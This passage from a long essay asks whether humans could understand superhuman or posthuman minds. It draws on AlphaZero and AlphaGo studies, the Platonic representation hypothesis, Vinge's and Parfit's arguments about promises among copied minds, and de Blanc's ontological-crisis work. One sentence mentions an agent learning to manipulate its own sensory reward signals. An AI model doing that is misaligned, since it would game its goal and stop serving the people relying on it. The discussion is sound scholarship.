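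The match may not extend to every part of such a network. In the network with 270 million parameters, Lomasov and colleagues found that the early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive the network's strong play. Guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally common. This result shows only that familiar concepts are hard to find in the deeper layers, and players might still be able to learn whatever is there.

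Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that AlphaZero had and human players lacked, and then to teach them. They represented a concept as a vector v in the network's internal activity. Let z⁺ₜ be that activity at step t of the line of play AlphaZero preferred, and z⁻ₜ the activity at the same step of an inferior line. They looked for a vector that used few of the network's units and satisfied

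v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Such a vector represents something more strongly present throughout the better plan than throughout the worse one. Vectors found with the inequality reversed represent things that the better plan avoids.

There was some evidence that people could learn something new from AlphaZero. In the activity of one late layer of its network, the researchers counted 8,269 independent directions for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857, or 5% fewer, for positions from grandmasters' games.

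Many of the candidate concepts were already familiar to players or applied to only one position. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it by example to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet have it, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games accounted for these concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates remained.

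Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts for them. One grandmaster solved 0 of 12 puzzles at first and 5 afterwards, another improved from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth solved 6 of 16 at first and 7 afterwards. Together they solved 13 puzzles before the lesson and 24 after it. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

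One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, so several moves later White could give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. Without the weakness, the same sacrifice would lose. Strong players know each part of the plan, but the combination and its timing were new. Another grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's solutions a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

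This is good evidence that experts can learn something from a stronger mind by studying its decisions, but the experiment was small. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from chance differences in difficulty. Schut and colleagues also point out that the lesson may only have prompted players to look for odd moves, although such strong players do this anyway.

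The experiment also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and a player can choose the right move without knowing why it is right.

### Go players after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers far more people. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and strong programs became widely available over the following year. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) assesses more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, it uses a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's best move.

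The quality of human play had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, and afterwards the difference was 0.09.

Shin and colleagues checked in several ways whether the players had merely memorised the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's first choice, and these moves also improved. So did the moves players made just after an opponent left the program's recommended line, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that had never occurred before, yet play improved well beyond that point. The players had evidently learned something they could apply to new positions.

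The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that professional players doing military service in Korea, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while others did. This makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement. The review also reports that the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

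People still play much worse than the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. If both ratings were on the same scale, the best human would be expected to win about one game in 1,600 (1/(1 + 10^(1285/400))). The plateau may mean that players had learned most of what they could from the programs and that the remaining gap comes from calculation. Or players may have learned the easy lessons first and need more time for the rest.

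### Whether different minds form the same concepts

AlphaZero may have developed human concepts because they are useful to anyone who plays chess. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes a much more general version of this idea. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, pictures, texts and sounds are partial views of one underlying reality, and neural networks trained on any of them should represent that reality in increasingly similar ways as they grow larger and better.

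To test this, researchers check whether two networks represent the same things as similar. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on words could both place dogs near wolves and far from teapots. Suppose one network processes 1,000 pictures and another processes their captions. For each picture, researchers find the ten others that the first network represents most similarly, then do the same for its caption in the second network. If the two lists share three items on average, the score is 0.3.

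If the hypothesis held for minds in general, a superintelligence's concepts would probably partly resemble ours, because both would have come from the same world. Some experiments support an even stronger version. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) cites work in which researchers translated between two networks' representations without any shared examples. One could match two unlabelled maps of the same country in a similar way, by comparing the distances between towns. The paper applies this idea to brain activity and recovers a space common to different people's brains directly from recordings. All the brains were human, however, so the result is only weak evidence about minds of a very different kind.

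*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, challenges the technical evidence that networks are converging. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their work suggests that part of the apparent agreement may reflect chance correlations, which become more likely as the space of possible correlations grows. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that even if two networks have similar internal structures, one must also show that both use them to represent the same thing. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that most studies of the hypothesis have used still images and language, and that few have examined networks that predict what will happen after an action. Anyone trying to understand a posthuman's plans would mainly need to know how it represents actions and their results.

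Even if convergence is strong, humans might not understand a more capable mind. The networks in these studies mostly learned from photographs people took and sentences people wrote, so some resemblance to human thought is unsurprising. The hypothesis also predicts that the most capable networks will resemble one another most. Two superintelligences might then understand each other very well, while humans would be to them what a small, early network is to a large one.

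### Checking a proof and understanding it

People can be sure that a stronger mind is right without understanding why, and machine-written mathematics now provides examples. Lean, a proof assistant, checks whether each step of a proof in a formal language follows by fixed rules. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

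A mathematician who runs the proof checker Lean on a formal proof can become almost certain that the theorem is true without reading the argument. She still has to understand the theorem's statement, including every definition in it, to know what Lean has confirmed. To understand the proof, she must also be able to outline why it works, and perhaps use its method on another problem.

Some obstacles to understanding are only a matter of quantity. One mathematician reading a manuscript a week would need almost fourteen years to finish the collection. Hanson's remark about groups suggests that a few hundred mathematicians could divide it up and finish in a month.

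A single proof can be too long even for a group. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that one can colour the whole numbers up to 7,824 red or blue without giving the same colour to any three numbers for which a² + b² = c², but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, which a person reading 1,200 characters a minute would need more than 300,000 years to finish. No step in it requires a concept that people lack, so this isn't a case of cognitive closure. People don't have an explanation short enough to keep in mind, and there may not be one.

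Evidence of closure might instead be a short proof that Lean had accepted but whose method no specialist could explain or reuse after years of study. Mathematicians have not had OpenAI's manuscripts long enough to know whether any contains such a proof. Even if one did, a better teacher might still be able to explain the method.

### From board games to a general mind

Experts in chess and Go can learn some of what a superhuman program has learned and apply it to new positions. This is easier than understanding a superintelligence would be, because the program's goal is known, the whole situation is visible on the board, and the result soon shows who was right. Schut and colleagues also chose concepts they had already taught to another program, and they set aside the part of AlphaZero's strength that comes from computing power alone.

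A superintelligence's decisions might also depend on many unfamiliar concepts at once. Suppose a person has an 8 in 13 chance of learning any one of them, which is the proportion of concepts on which the grandmasters improved. If the chances are independent and a decision depends on ten such concepts, she has less than a 1% chance of learning them all. She could therefore understand most of the concepts behind each decision but rarely all of them, although these assumptions are crude and more time would help her.

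The grandmasters, however, had only AlphaZero's moves to learn from, because it could not explain them or answer questions. A superintelligence that wanted people to understand it could find out what confused each listener and try other explanations. Hanson's argument gives some reason to expect this would often succeed.

An explanation simple enough for a person to follow might leave out the considerations that decided the matter. A chess grandmaster who suspects such an omission can play out the moves and see what happens. A government that took a superintelligence's economic advice could not rerun the decade to check it, so its ministers might never learn that the explanation they understood had left out the deciding reasons.

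## Moral concepts that depend on facts about human life

Someone who cannot follow a posthuman's reasons may still ask whether it kept its word, but Vinge doubted that even questions like this would apply to posthumans. He wrote that the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes minds that stay separate, change little and can exchange only a little information. Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that speakers convey only about 39 bits of information a second, whereas Vinge thought a link into the optic nerve might carry a million. He expected posthuman minds to communicate at such rates, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem.

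Vinge gave this argument in two sentences. Spelled out, it seems to be:

1. Moral concepts such as promise and murder apply only where certain facts hold, including the fact that each person has one mind, which stays separate from other minds for a lifetime.
2. Posthumans will copy, merge and resize minds, so these facts will not hold for them.
3. So present moral concepts will not apply to posthumans.

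Philosophers call the relation in step 1 presupposition. "Has she stopped smoking?" presupposes that she used to smoke. If she never did, neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer. Likewise, "Did she keep her promise?" would have no good answer if nobody counted as the woman who made it.

Philosophers had tied moral rules to facts about human life long before Vinge. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that rules about property are useful only because goods are scarce and people's generosity is limited. If nature gave everyone all they wanted, he thought, nobody would have come up with the idea of property. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people need a rule against killing partly because they are easy to kill. If they had unbreakable shells, one obvious reason for the rule would disappear.

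Hume and Hart each connected a particular rule with a particular fact. Hume even thought that every social virtue except justice would flourish in a world of plenty. Vinge's conclusion covers the whole frame of good and evil, so it needs a similar argument for each main concept in that frame.

### What each concept presupposes

Suppose that a mind is a program, which a computer can copy exactly or blend with another.

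| Concept | What it presupposes | What copying or merging would do |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The person who gave her word is still there to keep it | Two copies would remember giving it. After enough mergers, nobody might count as having given it |
| Murder | Killing someone ends a life that nothing can restore | Deleting one of two new copies would destroy a few minutes of memories. Deleting the only copy would still end a life |
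| Desert | The person who suffers the punishment committed the crime | Both copies would remember the crime. Punishing a merged mind would also punish whoever the criminal merged with |
| Equality | There is a definite number of people, which nobody can change at will | A voter who doubled her numbers 20 times would have over a million votes |
| Consent | The person who agrees is the person who bears the result | A merged mind might remember both agreeing and refusing |
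| Suffering | Something feels pain | Copying a mind in pain would leave at least as much pain as before |

Copying people would disrupt equality and desert the most, because applying these concepts requires counting individuals or tracing them through time. Some of these problems could be fixed, for example by giving all the copies of one voter a single vote to share. The concept of suffering hardly depends on minds being separate. Philosophers disagree about whether pain in two identical minds is twice as bad as pain in one, but the pain is bad on either view. Step 1 of the argument is therefore true of some moral concepts but false of at least one important one, suffering.

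The presuppositions also fail to varying degrees in ordinary life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses at ninety that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. Parfit thought the man might no longer deserve punishment, because his mind at ninety has so little connection to his mind at twenty. Anyone who agrees is already applying the concept of desert to someone whose mind has changed a great deal.

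### One promise, copied and merged

Suppose Ann, whose mind is a program, has promised her brother that she will look after their father. A computer then makes two copies of the program, Ann-1 and Ann-2, erases the original and starts the copies on identical machines. Both remember making the promise, and neither has a better claim to be the woman who made it.

Parfit discussed a similar case in which surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both people who wake up remember his life. Parfit argued that the man would have survived if only one half had. When both halves survive, he cannot be both people, because he is one person and they are two, and nothing makes him one of them rather than the other. Parfit concluded that the man is neither, but denied that this is as bad as death, because each of the two has the man's memories, intentions and character, and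 has them because the man did. Parfit called this connection relation R and argued that it contains what matters in survival, with or without identity.

If promises follow relation R, both copies inherit Ann's promise, but her father does not become entitled to twice the care. When partners jointly owe a debt, the law lets the creditor demand the whole sum from either of them but collect it only once. Ann's brother could treat Ann-1 and Ann-2 in the same way. The rule wouldn't work for every promise. If Ann had been engaged, both copies would remember accepting the proposal, and her fiancé could presumably marry only one of them.

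On Tuesday Ann-2 merges with Carl, a stranger who has promised his wife that he will never leave Lisbon. Parfit wrote that if a man who loves Wagner and votes for socialists fuses with one who hates Wagner and votes for conservatives, the result will be a tone-deaf floating voter. The merged mind of Ann-2 and Carl remembers both promises and may be only half as determined to keep either. It cannot keep both if Ann's father lives in Leeds and needs someone at his bedside.

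People already know what to think about someone who knowingly puts herself in this position. Before merging with anyone, Ann-2 should have asked her brother to release her from the promise or made sure that Ann-1 would provide the care. The concept of a promise still applies, and the promise gives Ann-2 a reason not to merge.

The person who receives a promise can also change. Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit an estate and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. In middle age, he begs her to revoke it. She may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists. This problem can arise without any new technology, and a reader can understand it without giving up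 the concept of a promise.

The concept stops applying only if merging is much more thorough. Suppose Ann makes a copy of herself, and both copies then merge in equal parts with different strangers. Each day after that, every mind that contains some of her does the same. After n days there are 2ⁿ such minds, and 1/2ⁿ of each comes from Ann. After ten days there are 1,024, and about a thousandth of each one's memories and aims come from her. The shares still add up to one whole Ann, but no single mind contains enough of her to count as the person who made the promise, so her brother can't hold anyone to it.

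Step 2 of Vinge's argument must therefore mean that posthumans will merge often and with almost anyone, not just that they could. But they would have good reasons to hold back. Companies split and merge too, and people still sign contracts with them because the law determines which successor owes each debt. Posthumans who needed to rely on one another's future conduct could adopt a similar rule.

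They might also describe themselves in other ways. In his 1971 article "Personal Identity", Parfit imagined beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. He suggested that such a being could speak of its past and future selves, and of how closely it is connected with each, without asking which of them is the same person as itself. A debt could pass to later selves through these connections, as a dead person's debts pass to their estate.

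### Experience without a subject

Ann's brother can ask her copies what they want, but this may be impossible with the swarm that Roden imagined, whose experiences would have no self at their centre. Roden argues that such a being might lack autonomy, to which liberal political theories give great weight. John Rawls described autonomy as the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. This requires the ability to evaluate one's own actions and desires, and the swarm may have no sense that any desire is its own. It might also be unable to experience itself as having a life that could go better or worse. Roden concludes that Vinge's concern about good and evil seems warranted if experience without a self is possible.

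He is probably right about autonomy. If nobody in the swarm can accept or refuse an offer, it makes little sense to seek the swarm's consent, and interfering with the swarm would not override anyone's choice.

His point about welfare is less convincing. A newborn probably has no idea that she has a life, but colic is still bad for her. Pain may even be bad when it belongs to nobody. The eighth-century Buddhist monk Śāntideva argued that no suffering has an owner, because there are no selves, and that people should prevent it simply because it is suffering. If he was right about selves, humans have always lacked a subject, as the swarm does, and have practised ethics anyway.

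A philosopher who thinks pain is bad only because it is bad for somebody will reject Śāntideva's argument. She would then have to decide whether the swarm contains one subject, a thousand small ones or none, and it isn't clear what evidence could settle this. The swarm's experiences might also include nothing like pain or pleasure. The concept of suffering would then still make sense, but it wouldn't help people judge how well the swarm's existence was going.

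Even if posthumans have no selves, the beings they harm may have them. Roden describes Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for any conscious person to keep up, and inhabited planets end up as raw material. It may make no sense to blame the agents, but "killed" would still be the right word for what happened to the people who lived on those planets. Vinge's argument mainly concerns relations among posthumans. Unaltered humans would still be separate, slow and easy to kill, so the argument gives much less reason to expect present concepts to stop applying to what posthumans do to humans.

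### Harari's version

The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought a similar claim to a much larger audience in *Sapiens* (2014). Smithsonian Magazine's introduction to an interview with him says he believes the human species will evolve into something new within a couple of hundred years. Harari compares the coming change to the Big Bang in the book's last chapter. He suggests that the concepts that give the human world meaning, such as me and you, men and women, and love and hate, may become irrelevant, and that anything beyond that point is meaningless to people now.

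Harari's examples depend on different facts. "Me" and "you" depend on minds staying separate, which copying and merging could end. "Men" and "women" depend on sexed bodies, which a mind running on a computer may not have. Hate requires only that one mind wants another to suffer, so two minds that had merged could still hate a third.

His conclusion about meaning doesn't follow even if every concept on the list becomes irrelevant. France has no serfs today, so the concept of a serf no longer applies to French farmers. A medieval serf who heard this would have understood it and might have welcomed it. In the same way, "Nobody there owns anything" uses our concept of ownership to describe a world where it no longer applies. People can often learn something important about a society from such a description.

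Harari himself urges readers to influence the direction scientists take, and ends the chapter by asking what people want to want. Readers could make little use of this advice if nothing after the posthuman transition meant anything to them.

### Good's rule for unequal minds

Vinge believed some ethics would survive. The NASA symposium version of his essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), credits I. J. Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had proposed it. He called it a "wonderful, paradoxical idea" and admitted that most of his friends didn't believe it, because it is so hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

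To follow this rule, a mind needs only to recognise that some minds are weaker than itself and that its actions can help or harm them. It need not be anyone's equal or stay the same for long. The rule therefore relies on very few of the facts that Vinge expected to disappear.

Hume had considered the same kind of relationship when he imagined rational creatures who live among people but are too weak to resist them or to make them feel the effects of resentment. He thought that people ought to treat such creatures gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could own no property. After a posthuman transition, humans would be the weaker creatures. If Hume was right and the gap in power was large enough, posthumans ought to treat humans kindly but would owe them no justice.

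It is still unclear what would motivate a posthuman to follow the Meta-Golden Rule, since it receives nothing useful from humans in return. It may hope that an even greater mind will be equally kind to it, but its kindness to humans can't bring that about unless the greater mind notices and cares. This makes the rule a poor basis for predicting how posthumans will behave, even if it is correct as a moral claim.

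Vinge also suggested that the bandwidth of the connection between minds might be used to tell self from others. Under a simple rule, two minds that exchange a million bits a second might count as one self, while two people talking would count as two. But then anyone who forced a fast enough link on two unwilling people would make them one self, and neither would have any further claim against the other. The natural objection is that they never agreed to the link, which relies on the older concept of consent between separate people.

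### The Crow after the buffalo

Copying a mind is still hypothetical, but the facts on which a people's ideals depend have changed before. The philosopher Jonathan Lear studied one such change, among the Crow of the western United States, in *Radical Hope* (2006). As the philosopher Charles Taylor explains in his review, *A Different Kind of Courage* (2007), the Crow lived by hunting, mainly buffalo, and fought neighbouring tribes to keep enough territory to hunt in. Near the end of the nineteenth century, under heavy pressure, they gave up this life and moved onto a reservation.

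The Crow chief Plenty Coups told his life story to Frank B. Linderman shortly before his death in 1932, according to the Publishers Weekly review of Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope*. He said that when the buffalo went away the hearts of his people fell to the ground, and added, "After this nothing happened." Lear takes that last sentence almost literally.

A Crow warrior won honour by counting coups, which were particular kinds of brave exploit. One was to plant a stick in the ground in front of the enemy, after which he had to hold that line or die. On the reservation a man could still push a stick into the ground, but this no longer counted as a coup because there was no enemy to hold a line against. Lear compares two diners. One orders a buffalo burger after the last buffalo has died, so the kitchen cannot fill her order. The other lives in a time when restaurants no longer exist, so nothing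 she says could be an order. Lear thinks that a Crow warrior on the reservation was like the second diner, because he could not even try to count coup.

The loss spread because war was part of almost everything the Crow did. Taylor quotes the anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited them about a century before Lear's book. Lowie found that both boys and girls took their names from a famous man's exploits, and that people prayed mainly for success in war. A father could no longer teach his sons the skills he had expected to pass on. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

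Plenty Coups did carry over the Crow practice of seeking guidance in dreams. In his youth he had gone into the wilderness and dreamed that the traditional life would end, but that his people could survive if they listened like the chickadee, a bird that in Crow tradition learns by watching others. He later used the dream to present farming and cooperation with the United States as a Crow way of going on. He urged young people to attend universities and led delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep control of large territories. Lear calls his attitude radical hope, meaning hope for a future good that those who hope for it do not yet have the concepts to understand.

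Lear also thinks that Plenty Coups needed a new concept of courage. The traditional concept was "thick", meaning that it came with detailed instructions, such as never to retreat from the planted stick. The new, "thin" concept required a person to look clearly at a frightening situation and act well without knowing how things would turn out. It could apply on a farm or in a government office as well as in battle.

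The Crow may not have lost as much as Lear suggests. Lear relies heavily on one remark by Plenty Coups, who goes on to say in Linderman's book that Linderman had seen for himself what happened to the Crow after the buffalo left. Plenty Coups may only have been explaining why he did not want to continue the story. Lear considers the simpler reading that Plenty Coups was expressing grief, but sets it aside.

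Hubert Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objects that Lear confuses a way of life that has become impossible with one that has become unintelligible. A man who has lost the woman he loves cannot have her back but still understands why he wants her, whereas a man who has fallen out of love can no longer see what he loved in her. Both of Lear's diners can still long for a buffalo burger, so the old pleasure is impossible for them but still intelligible. Dreyfus writes that a diner would find it unintelligible only by becoming a vegetarian who cannot conceive of anyone wanting a buffalo burger. Plenty Coups buried his coup stick in the grave of the Unknown Soldier, and Dreyfus asks whether the life of a warrior had become impossible for him or had stopped making sense.

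Dreyfus's distinction also applies to posthumans. Frequent merging might leave Ann's descendants unable to make promises, but they could still understand why people once valued promises, and might even miss being able to make them. To show that they would no longer understand promises, Vinge would need a further argument about how their interests and feelings would change.

Counting coup also became possible again. Lear ends his book with a Crow ceremony for returning warriors, which had lapsed but was revived as Crow soldiers fought in American wars. During the Second World War, Joe Medicine Crow touched an enemy soldier in combat, took an enemy's weapon, led a successful war party and captured horses from German SS officers. When he came home, Crow elders accepted these as the four deeds that make a man a war chief. Lear had written that counting coups makes sense only in a world of intertribal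 warfare, but the elders were evidently willing to apply the concept to a war in Germany.

People's obligations to one another seem to have survived better than the ideal of the warrior. Nancy Sherman (2009), in *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*, notes that Lear reconstructs the Crow's point of view in the first person, as "I" and "we", rather than in terms of what one person owes another. Taylor mentions that the American and Canadian governments repeatedly broke their agreements with Indian nations. People could still recognise these as broken promises after the buffalo hunt ended. The Sioux chief Sitting Bull challenged Plenty Coups by calling cooperation with the government dishonourable, so the two men could still disagree about honour too.

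### Values that vanish and values that people reinterpret

Research on technology offers many less drastic examples of what the philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and others call technomoral change. The contraceptive pill, for instance, may have made people more tolerant of sex outside marriage. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) say they are describing changes in social morality, meaning what people believe and do about right and wrong, and are taking no position on whether right and wrong themselves ever change. Likewise, a posthuman society that had no use for the word "cruel" might still be cruel, because its having no use for the word would be a fact about its social morality.

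*Value Change and Technological Design* distinguishes the emergence of a new value from a change in how people understand an existing one. Privacy is an example of the second. According to TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*, people used to connect privacy with having a space of their own and now connect it mainly with their personal data. TU Delft also describes values that changed only in priority. For example, car designers once thought mainly of the safety of drivers and passengers, and now give equal weight to other road users.

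A value can also disappear. One test is whether people who held the old value would recognise the new complaints, and whether people now still find the old ones compelling. A Victorian who hated her neighbours looking through her windows would soon see why people object to a company reading their messages, so people have reinterpreted privacy. But few people now think that a man who ignores an insult and refuses to duel has lost anything worth having. The duellist's idea of honour has largely vanished, although historians can still explain it.

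Mechanical ventilators changed the concept of death in something like the way copying might change the concept of a person. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working soon stopped breathing, and her heart stopped too. Ventilators separated these events by keeping the heart beating after the brain had failed. According to *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink, 2025), the concept of brain death gained ground after a Harvard Medical School committee published a report in 1968. Doctors used the concept to justify switching off life support and taking organs for transplant, under a rule that removing the organs must not kill the donor.

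Once ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped functioning, people still used the concept of death, but they had to decide which of the two facts mattered more. Some still dispute the choice. Similarly, if Ann were copied, someone could have her memories without being the only person who has them. Parfit's argument that relation R matters more than identity is a proposal about which of these facts people should care about.

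Hopster and colleagues discuss the strong thesis that every moral change requires a new or altered concept. When people start to own things in virtual worlds, for example, the concept of ownership itself changes. If the thesis is true, altered concepts are a normal part of moral history, and predicting that posthumans will alter ours is much less dramatic than predicting that ours will lapse. Hopster and colleagues add that familiar concepts can hold back change, because people use them to interpret new things.

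Promising could survive in an altered form among posthumans who assigned every obligation to a successor before they merged. If Ann had promised to look after her father and nobody did so after she merged, her brother would know which mind to complain to, and that mind would understand what it had failed to do. Promising would disappear among minds that merged every day and kept no record of who owed what, but an old man would still suffer if nobody gave him the care he needed.

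## Translating values into a new set of categories

If posthumans passed each promise on to a successor, they would have found something in their new world to play the role that a single person plays in ours. The same kind of problem arises whenever people value something and then discover that the world is not made of the things they thought it was.

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It first promotes compassion and church attendance, then learns enough about the human mind to discover that nobody has a soul. Someone who cares about her grandmother's table can adjust more easily if she learns from physics that it is mostly empty space, because the table still exists and she only has to accept that it consists of atoms.

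An ontology is the set of things and states an agent uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent adopts a better ontology and its goal, defined in the old one, is no longer well defined. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) gives the example of a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster upgrades the robot's model of the world to modern particle physics. Its goal refers to coins but its new model contains only particles, so its program crashes. The coins still exist, and the robot only needs a way to find them among the particles. One reader of Wei Dai's post thought the problem is far harder when part of the old ontology isn't real, as with souls.

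An agent could avoid such crises if its goal referred only to its own sensations, since it will still have those after any change of theory. De Blanc rejected this solution because designers want an agent to change the world, and its sensory signals are only a proxy that it might learn to manipulate. A goal that refers to basic physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, would also be fairly safe, but Tegmark sees no reason to think people would want any such goal achieved. Even a slightly less basic goal is at risk. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* considers an agent that wants as much diamond as possible, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. If the agent's way of representing carbon changes, it may no longer be able to identify diamond.

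### Mapping new states to old ones

De Blanc proposed a method for models with a finite number of states. It uses a utility function U, which assigns each state a number, higher for better states. The old model is O₀ and the new one is O₁.

1. Each model specifies how likely each action is to move the agent from one state to another, and how likely each observation is in each state.
2. A map φ translates every state of O₁ into probabilities over the states of O₀. A second map, ψ, translates in the other direction.
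3. To test the maps, start with a state of O₁, translate it with φ, use O₀ to predict the result of an action, and translate that prediction back with ψ. The answer should match what O₁ predicts directly. The same test should work starting from O₀, and translated states should also lead to the right observations.
4. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), measures each mismatch. P is the model's own prediction and Q is the prediction made through the maps. The divergence is zero when they agree and very large when Q almost rules out something that P makes likely. The agent chooses the φ and ψ with the smallest total.
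5. The utility of a new state s is the expected utility of the old states it maps to: U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U₀(o).

The chosen maps therefore lose as little as possible of the information that the agent uses for prediction.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four squares, it can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best mapping from ten runs of a search program matched each end of the new model to the same end of the old one and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other square had 0, as most people would expect. The even split did not affect the result here because both old inner squares had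 utility 0.

### A patient who is neither alive nor dead

The split matters more when the two old states differ in value. Suppose a doctor in the 1940s classifies patients as alive, with a utility of 1, or dead, with a utility of 0. In her model, a living patient shows a sign of life at every check and a dead one never does. Then ventilators make it possible for a patient's heart to keep beating after his brain has stopped working, so she adopts a model with three states. At each check she tests either the pulse or the brain's reflexes, with equal probability, so a patient in the middle state shows a sign of life half the time.

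If the map only has to match her observations, it has one perfect solution:

| New state | Chance of a sign of life | Probability of "alive" | Probability of "dead" | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and brain working | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only heart working | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Neither working | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The middle state fits both old states equally well, so its utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

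De Blanc's full score also covers how states change over time. If the doctor can only wait, and waiting never changes a patient's condition, the even split is no longer the best map. If she translates "only heart working" into the old model and back, she should end up where she started, so "alive" or "dead" must sometimes translate back as "only heart working". The total mismatch is smaller if just one of them does. Two maps tie for the lowest score, 2.18 using natural logarithms, while the best map with an even split scores 2.48. One of the two sends "only heart working" to "alive" with probability 0.79, and the other with probability 0.21.

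Neither model provides a reason to prefer one map over the other, yet the two maps support opposite decisions. Suppose a new operation has a 50% chance of restoring such a patient to health and a 50% chance of killing him, so its expected utility is 0.5. A doctor who gave the patient's present condition a utility of 0.79 would refuse to operate, while one who gave it 0.21 would go ahead.

### Where the method breaks down

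The doctor could average the two maps and get ½ again, but she would have no better reason for that number than for the others. The problem is that her utility function does not affect the choice of map. If she tested the pulse nine times out of ten, the map that matched her observations would give the patient a utility of 0.9, even though he had not changed. The method preserves what helps to predict a patient's condition, which may not be what anyone values about it. For example, better predictions would not settle the dispute over brain death.

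In an early LessWrong discussion of Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one reader complained that the choice of Kullback–Leibler divergence seemed unexplained. Another thought it premature to look for an algorithm when so many hard philosophical problems were involved. De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc and wrote that he hoped only to open the subject.

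Several translations can also fit equally well when the old concept was clear. Suppose a man wants his daughter to live as many years as possible, and then learns about relativity. If she flies at 80% of the speed of light while 50 years pass on Earth, she ages 30 years. He can translate "years she lives" as years on Earth or as years on her own clock. The two measures agree almost exactly at the speeds of cars and aircraft, so his earlier choices don't show which he meant.

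Some new states may have no counterpart, but de Blanc's map still has to assign them to old states, because the probabilities for each new state must add up to one. Suppose a mind running on a computer talks cheerfully to the doctor about its plans. It has no pulse and no reflexes, so the map that matches her checks would classify it as dead and give it a utility of 0. She could let the map return no answer when even the best match is poor, but she would have to choose the cutoff for a poor match.

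People might also remove the mismatch by changing the new minds. Kulveit (2025), in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, argues that AI systems don't need a narrow idea of the self as one running instance, but may acquire it because people shape them to resemble humans. Human concepts would then apply to these systems more easily, but only because people had made them fit.

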